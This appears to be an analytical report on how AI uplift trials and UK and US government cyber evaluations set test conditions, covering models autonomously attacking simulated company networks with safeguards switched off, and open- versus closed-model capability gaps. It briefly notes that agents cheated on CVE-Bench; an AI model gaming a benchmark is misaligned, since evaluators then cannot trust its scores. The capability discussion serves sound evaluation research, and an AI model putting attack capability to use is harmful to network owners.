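| Format | People | Without a model | With a model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions on laboratory troubleshooting | Novices | 5% | 28% | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
| Computer task, programming | Novices who can program | 17% | 78% | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
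| Written attack plan, 2023 models | Teams with mixed skills | 3.5 out of 9 | 3.3 out of 9 | Mouton and colleagues |
| Laboratory work, all three core tasks | Novices | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded | Hong and colleagues |

The contrast between computer tasks and laboratory work is the most informative because many of the same models were available in both trials, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Newer models therefore can't explain why novices gained a lot on computer tasks but little, if anything, in the laboratory.

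Strong models helped novices succeed when the novices could submit something close to what the model had written, but even then they left much of the model's ability unused. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. In the laboratory, where participants also had to notice wrong answers and perform each step by hand, the same kind of help produced no measurable gain in completing the core tasks.

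The trials differ in more than format. The laboratory measure required success on three tasks, so a gain on only one of them might not show up in the result. Novices might have gained more from the models with a longer trial or easier tasks. Laboratory work may well be a barrier for novices, but one trial with nine successes can't establish how large that barrier is or how long it will last.

The results on written plans are the hardest part of this comparison to interpret. RAND tested 2023 models, some of which refused many requests. Anthropic found a clear gain in 2026, but it used a model with its refusals removed and users who already had doctorates. These two trials don't show how much a current model would improve a novice's plan.

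### Design problems and proposed remedies

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies, and identified nine recurring problems. Biology was the most common subject. One problem is deciding what the control group may use. Some of the interviewees' studies allowed only basic tools such as internet search, while others provided human experts or other software.

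This choice can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed with the tools of 2023, 30% with a free open-weight model and 35% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points over the 2023 tools but only 5 over the open-weight model. The larger figure measures how much AI has changed the threat, and the smaller one measures how much this release would add. Anthropic compares its models with the tools of 2023. If developers compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small gains could add up to a large one that no single trial revealed.

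People in control groups may also use AI secretly, or accidentally because many search engines now display AI answers. Active Site blocked AI tools on its laptops and network, and only four of the 76 people in its control group reported using AI for the study. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggest keeping the groups physically apart and letting participants admit violations afterwards without penalty, so that researchers can exclude the affected data.

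Participants' skill with AI is another source of error. A trial may find little uplift because its novices don't know how to use a chatbot, and that result may no longer hold once novices learn. McCaslin and colleagues report that most of their interviewees wanted participants in tests of maximum capability to have training in AI tools or prior experience with them. Giving both groups the same training keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of training for an effect of the model. But a short course may not be enough. After Active Site's four hours of training, 40% of participants with access to models still never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Researchers can also measure AI skill beforehand and spread skilled users evenly between the groups.

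Motivation is harder to reproduce, because a volunteer may give up where a determined criminal would continue. In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Scale AI and SecureBio paid most participants in the written tasks an hourly rate with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to try hard. Researchers can hide from graders which participants have a model, but the participants themselves know, and their expectations may affect their effort.

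Small samples are common, but whether a sample is too small depends on how large a gain would matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers choose the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, as in Active Site's trial, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 55 people per group, and detecting a doubling takes more than 500.

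By that standard, Active Site's trial was large enough to detect a fivefold gain, and its confidence interval makes a gain that large very unlikely. The trial was far too small to rule out a doubling, which could still matter a great deal because twice as many of the people who try would succeed.

Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has created a new ability. This makes sense if the true success rate without the model is zero, but a small control group can also have no successes by chance. If one of ten people with a model succeeds and none of ten without it do, the ratio is infinite because of one person, who could have succeeded by luck.

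They also want researchers to register their methods in advance and to use equivalence tests, which check whether the results rule out uplift above a chosen size. Under this rule, failing to find a significant difference would not count as a finding of safety. They would add a third condition to every trial, in which the model works alone, to show whether people improve on the model or merely pass on its answers.

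*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends describing in detail how a model changes the way people work, rather than making statistical power the goal, since regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions can show why a model helps or fails, as Active Site's records did. But a developer deciding whether to release a model faces something close to a yes-or-no question, and closely observing a few volunteers can't show how often novices would succeed.

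Even a large trial may be out of date by the time it is published. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. GPT-5 came out during the trial, so the participants didn't have the same models throughout. Developers can also change a model without announcing it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. The interviewees want developers to keep fixed versions available for the length of a study, which would make the results easier to interpret but wouldn't make them more current.

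To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running new human trials mainly when the prediction is worrying. The predictions would have to be based on earlier trials, and too few of those are comparable to make the predictions reliable. The laboratory trial also gives reason for caution, because its models had strong biology scores but participants achieved far less success than experts had predicted. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest a standard set of tasks, which would make trials of different models comparable.

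### Whether experts can stand in for novices

Developers have practical reasons to test with experts instead of novices. A dozen experts can examine a model in days, while Active Site needed 153 people and eight weeks for its novice study. Expert tests also expose fewer people to dangerous knowledge. OpenAI limited the size of its 2024 study to reduce this exposure.

A test with experts can also set a rough upper limit on what novices could do, just as a strong red team's results can set one for weaker attackers. If experts can't produce a workable plan with a model's help, novices probably can't either.

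When experts succeed with a model, their success is weak evidence that novices could do the same, because the experts may have supplied the missing knowledge themselves. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Experts guiding the model produced attack scenarios that they rated largely feasible, but a group of Anthropic's science fellows with similar instructions produced plans with serious gaps.

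Experts can also underestimate how much a model would help a novice. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may simply not notice errors outside their own field.

These two errors work in opposite directions, so evaluators can't correct for them by adding a fixed margin to the experts' ratings. Evaluators would need trials in which novices and experts attempt the same tasks, with and without the same model. OpenAI's 2024 study came closest to this, but it gave the two groups different versions of GPT-4.

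When experts succeed, a developer can either also test novices or assume that they would succeed too. Anthropic has made that assumption for its recent models, treating the models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds and applying safeguards accordingly. It may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art.

That policy avoids waiting months for a trial, but it leaves the size of the danger unknown. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to expand its tests with people and conduct independent risk assessments. The case for testing novices directly is even stronger for open-weight models, because their developers can't rely on safeguards.

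## How government evaluations set and report test conditions

Government evaluators rarely have months for a trial with volunteers. When an important new model appears, AISI in the UK and CAISI in the United States usually have AI agents attempt technical tasks without human help, and they publish results within weeks. Ministers and company boards act on these results, but the published reports vary considerably in how fully they describe the test conditions.

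### Grades for tasks, not for users

AISI has a suite of 96 narrow cyber tasks, each of which tests a particular skill such as cryptography or taking apart a compiled program. It grades them by the experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses 70 of them:

| Grade | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
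|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity knowledge, such as a data analyst's | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The grade describes the task rather than the user, since an agent attempts the tasks at every level alone. Expert-level tasks are ones for which a person would usually need ten years' experience. No model could complete them before April 2025, but in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. The test didn't measure what a beginner or a ten-year veteran could do with the model's help.

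A high score on expert tasks may still matter a great deal for beginners, because a beginner can operate an agent that needs only a simple instruction. Sperisen and colleagues drew that conclusion from RAND's retest with Claude Code, although researchers operated the agent. A high score on non-expert tasks shows only that the model can do easy work, so it is much less informative about beginners than the name "non-expert" suggests.

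An "expert-level" model also may not be able to replace an expert. Someone with ten years' experience can choose a target, notice that a client's network is unusual and decide when to stop, but a narrow task doesn't test these skills.

The descriptions of the grades have changed over time, and the grades themselves may have too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates apprentice level with less than one year of experience, while the newer definitions put it at one to three years. The report describes models as progressing from apprentice tasks in 2023 to expert tasks in 2025. A reader who applied the newer definitions to that history would conclude that the 2023 models matched people with up to three years' experience.

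Token budgets can also differ between grades. For the most recent models in its April results, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier grades and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. A model's scores therefore understate how much harder the upper two grades are, because the model had 20 times the budget on them.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

AISI also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI gave the agent network access, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens in each of ten attempts.

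Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three complete attacks raised that average. They account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the other seven attempts averaged fewer than 18, not much better than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview seems to have got stuck at similar points to the older model in many runs, but sometimes it got past them and finished.

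The AI Security Institute acknowledged that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. It also expected the model to do better with more than 100 million tokens.

AISI did not state whether the model's safeguards were on. If they were, refusals could explain some of the seven incomplete attempts, and a version without safeguards might have done better. AISI also did not describe how much work its staff had put into the scaffold or the instructions. The three completed attempts are strong evidence that the model could carry out such an attack, but the seven failures are harder to interpret.

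A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had also completed it in 3 of 10, but if both versions were equally capable, a difference at least as large as the one between them would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed, is better evidence that the model improved.

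### How far open-weight models lag behind

In its July comparison, AISI estimates that recent open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones. It measures the gap by finding a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two release dates.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed models on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Gets as far as Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
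| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Does worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

A gap of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 well but is too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that wasn't among the leaders in cyber tasks even when it came out. DeepSeek's gap on this test must therefore be more than seven months.

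On the narrow tasks, each model had five attempts with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. This low limit could understate the closed models' lead over GLM-5.2. Newer models tend to make better use of large budgets, and the closed models might be able to do much more with 50 million tokens than GLM-5.2 could.

AISI checked whether the token limit had affected its comparison of open and closed models by running its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt. Each open model matched the same closed models as before. This answers most of the objection to the limit for narrow tasks. The check changed both the tasks and the token budget, so two opposite effects could in principle have cancelled out, but the simpler explanation is that the limit made little difference.

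The limit may matter more on long attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although it had up to 100 million tokens. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble keeping a long plan going. The institute gives this comparison less weight than the one on narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges.

The critic of AISI's token counting suggested a ratio of about 20 to 1. At that ratio, AISI's 2.5 million tokens would count as 125,000 in other evaluations. The true ratio is probably smaller for short attempts, because the agent re-reads less text. But the objection is a reason to rely more on the 50-million-token check than on the original scores.

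The lack of tuning is a bigger weakness. AISI did not tailor its elicitation to the open-weight models, and it thinks its setup "likely slightly underestimates" their best performance, though it didn't measure by how much. AISI's experience elsewhere suggests that human effort can matter. When it used AI models to look for configuration errors in its cloud systems, the methods that took more human work gave more conclusive results.

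AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. By a rough calculation at that rate, if tuning let GLM-5.2 complete tasks that are 25% longer, the four-month gap would shrink by about a month and a half, to two and a half months. If it let the model complete tasks that are 80% longer, the gap would disappear.

Tuning the closed models in the same way would restore some of the gap between them and the open model, and give a fairer comparison of the developers' models. But to estimate when attackers will be able to do what a closed model does today, evaluators should tune the open model as thoroughly as attackers would, including by training it further.

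Equal token budgets can also differ widely in cost. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times. The extra runs would help with tasks the model sometimes solves, but not with tasks where every run stalls at the same step. AISI used other providers for the open models, so its costs may have been different.

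The gap also measures past progress. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on abilities that closed models had in February. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. So a defender can't assume that open models will match Mythos Preview four to seven months after its release.

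### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

In May 2026, CAISI estimated a longer gap for one of the same models, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI combined nine benchmarks from five fields, including mathematics and natural science, while AISI tested only cyber skills, so this estimate doesn't directly contradict AISI's five months.

CAISI's and AISI's cyber results for DeepSeek are broadly compatible. On CAISI's benchmark of difficult CTF challenges, the model solved 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. AISI had judged it comparable to Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6.

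NIST, of which CAISI is part, notes that CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. DeepSeek's model looked roughly equal to the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own technical report, but it did worse on several that the report had left out, including the cyber benchmark. A developer that chooses which tests to publish can improve its apparent position without changing any tool or budget.

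An earlier CAISI evaluation shows how little two benchmarks in the same field may agree. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss (open-weight, from OpenAI) | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |

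How the models ranked depended on the benchmark. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss by about 8 percentage points on CVE-Bench but lost to it by about 10 on Cybench. Opus 4 was level with GPT-5 on CVE-Bench but far behind it on Cybench.

CAISI's summary does not list the agents' tools, token budgets or safeguards, and refers readers to the methods section of an earlier report on DeepSeek models. It also does not specify whether the scores exclude cheating, which CAISI had found on its version of CVE-Bench, so differences of a few points on that benchmark deserve little weight.

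### Kimi K3, July 2026

The two governments' institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's next major model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A week after the release, the institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

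On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts, within the usual limit of 100 million tokens. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

That single success proves that the attack was possible for the model under these conditions, but it is not enough to estimate how often the model would succeed. With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 0.3% to 45%. At the lower end, a true rate of 0.25% would produce at least one success in ten independent attempts about 2.5% of the time (1 − 0.9975^10). At the upper end, a true rate of 44.5% would produce no more than one success about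 2.5% of the time.

At a 0.3% success rate, an attacker using the model would need about 330 attempts per success on average, compared with between two and three at 45%.

The institutes also reported that the two most capable closed models finished the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 finished it once. Two equally capable models would have results as far apart as one and seven only about 2% of the time, so Kimi K3 was almost certainly less reliable than the better of those two. But the difference between its one success and the three that Mythos Preview achieved in April is not statistically significant.

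The average number of steps gives a more stable comparison because it uses every attempt. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI reported for Opus 4.6, a model released about five months earlier. On this one range, that lag fits the gap AISI had measured for other open-weight models.

The second test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It awards points for each stage between triggering a flaw and taking full control. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with GLM-5.2's 24%, but it took full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3's true rate of full control on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

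Which of these figures matters more depends on the user. The zero is more relevant to a beginner who can't finish an incomplete exploit. An experienced exploit developer might save days if the model did the early stages, so the 32% score matters more for that person. The institutes didn't test either kind of user.

CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a scale that combines results from different benchmarks. On this scale, 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 20% chance of success to about 71%. CAISI based most models' positions on tasks from several areas of cybersecurity but had only ExploitBench results for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others.

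### What it means to switch safeguards off

The institutes tested the closed American models with "system-level safeguards disabled" to reduce refusals and measure their maximum abilities. They did not remove Kimi K3's safeguards in the same way, but those safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Testing the closed models without their safeguards is a reasonable way to compare abilities. With safeguards in place, refusals would have lowered those models' scores, and Kimi K3 might have looked closer to them in ability than it was.

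"System-level" usually refers to filters and monitoring around a model, not the refusals trained into it, so the American models may have kept their trained refusals. If they did, the test may still have understated their abilities. UK AISI and CAISI do not report how often the models refused.

The scores also don't show which model would be most useful to an attacker today, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on. For someone who can't get past those safeguards, a weaker model that complies may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. To measure this, evaluators would have to retest the closed models in their public form and report both sets of scores.

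Developers also offer several versions of the same model. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. A smaller group of approved security professionals, whom OpenAI continues to monitor, can use a version that refuses fewer cyber requests. A test without safeguards is closer to that group's experience than to an ordinary customer's, but it may still overstate what the group can do.

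### Zero Energy, December 2026

AISI's December test has the fullest public description of conditions of any government evaluation. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes the test's aim as finding out whether models could find and exploit a route through a company network that experts had reviewed for security. AISI built the test range with the security company SpecterOps.

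*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the operator gave the agents only an objective, which was to take administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. The agents started on a computer with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools. They could reach the network but had no login details for it and no internet access.

Constantin dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, to 10–13 November. The older GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The newer model was much faster and cheaper:

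| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million tokens per run, which AISI once used for some models on The Last Ones, almost every run would probably have counted as a failure.

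The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The setup error mentioned earlier was a misconfigured router in the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. They still had no login details, but in effect they began like attackers who already had a foothold in the network.

Repeating the test couldn't correct for this, because every run had the same fault. Twelve successes in twelve runs make it unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra was just lucky, since a model with a 78% success rate would do that well only about 5% of the time. But even a hundred more successes wouldn't have shown that the model could get in from outside. The result is good evidence about what the model can do after an initial break-in, but weak evidence about whether it can break in. AISI plans to test the two starting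 points separately in the next version.

Other conditions made the attack easier than some real ones. The range's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was narrow, so the test didn't show whether the models could stay hidden or do lasting damage.

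A real network might be easier in other ways. Zero Energy was small, with no cloud systems, real users or forgotten old software, all of which can give an attacker a way in. A larger network takes longer to explore, though. AISI could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent might improve them, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Expert steering could make a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could only make the model that already succeeded every time on this range faster.

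AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it. People in industry had already complained about tests becoming too easy too quickly. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his company's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The agents had additional training and help from human experts.

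Armadin sells AI security testing and would gain business if customers stopped trusting public benchmarks. But a well-funded attacker could use the same combination of training and expert help, and AISI's July comparison used no such tuning for the open-weight models. A government result from a standard setup may fall well short of what a specialist team could achieve, unless the model already passes every run. In that case, more elicitation can't raise its score, and evaluators need a harder test.

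### The American testing framework and NIST's new draft

The United States has also set up a process whose conditions are largely secret. Axios reported in July 2026 that federal agencies had until 1 August to establish classified benchmarks for the most advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had met its deadline for completing a framework under an executive order of 2 June. The framework covers tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and developers can choose whether to take part.

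In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public therefore can't tell who operates the models, what tools and budgets they get, or whether developers switch off safeguards for the tests.

Keeping the tasks secret prevents developers from training their models on them and agents from finding the answers online. Classified tests can also draw on intelligence agencies' knowledge of real attackers, which outside evaluators lack. But the government could keep the tasks secret and still disclose some of the test conditions. For example, it could reveal that an agent worked alone with 100 million tokens and no safeguards, without helping anyone to pass the test or attack a network.

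NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft, NIST AI 200-2, on which NIST invited comments from 7 August to 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a more general, four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own objectives. These assessments consist of "events" and "tools" that produce data about whatever the organisation wants to measure.

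The method is meant for many kinds of AI, from simple statistical models to agents, and its intended readers include business managers and procurement staff. NIST emphasises flexibility and real-world effects, which could encourage evaluators to think about actual users, who are missing from most of the cyber tests above. But results from a flexible method aren't necessarily comparable. Two organisations could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one tested it with a novice in a chat window and the other tested it as an agent with a $500 budget.

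The EU's conditions are easier to inspect because the elicitation requirements in its Code of Practice are public. But those requirements apply to companies' tests and do not describe how the European Commission itself tests models.

### The conditions side by side

In the table, "not stated" means the published account of the results doesn't give the information. Agents worked without human help in all five evaluations, so the operator only prepared and started them.

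| Evaluation | Operator | Tools | Budget | Safeguards | Elicitation effort | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, US, November 2025 (cyber tasks) | Evaluators start an agent | Not stated in the summary, which refers to an earlier report for methods | Not stated in the summary | Not stated in the summary | Not stated in the summary | None stated for the cyber results |
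| Claude Mythos Preview, UK, April 2026 | Evaluators direct an agent to attack | Network access; other tools not stated | Narrow tasks: 2.5 or 50 million tokens, 5 attempts. Range: 100 million, 10 attempts | Not stated | Not stated | No active defenders; no penalty for alarms; more tokens would probably help |
| Open-weight comparison, UK, July 2026 | Evaluators start an agent | Not stated | Narrow tasks: 2.5 million tokens, 5 attempts, with a check at 50 million. Range: 100 million, 10 attempts | Open models: rarely an obstacle. Closed models: not stated | Nothing specific for open models; not stated for closed ones | Cyber only; few ranges; probably understates open models |
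| Kimi K3, UK and US, July 2026 | Evaluators start an agent | Not stated | Range: 100 million tokens, 10 attempts. ExploitBench: not stated | Closed US models: system-level safeguards off. Kimi K3: its safeguards didn't prevent attempts | Not stated | Preliminary; few tests; no active defenders; planted route |
| Zero Energy, UK, December 2026 | Evaluators give an objective and nothing else | Kali Linux; no internet | GPT-6.2 Astra's median run: 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours, $168 | Cyber safeguards off | No human steering; the institute thinks a better scaffold could help | Unintended foothold; nobody responding to alerts; small network; narrow goal |
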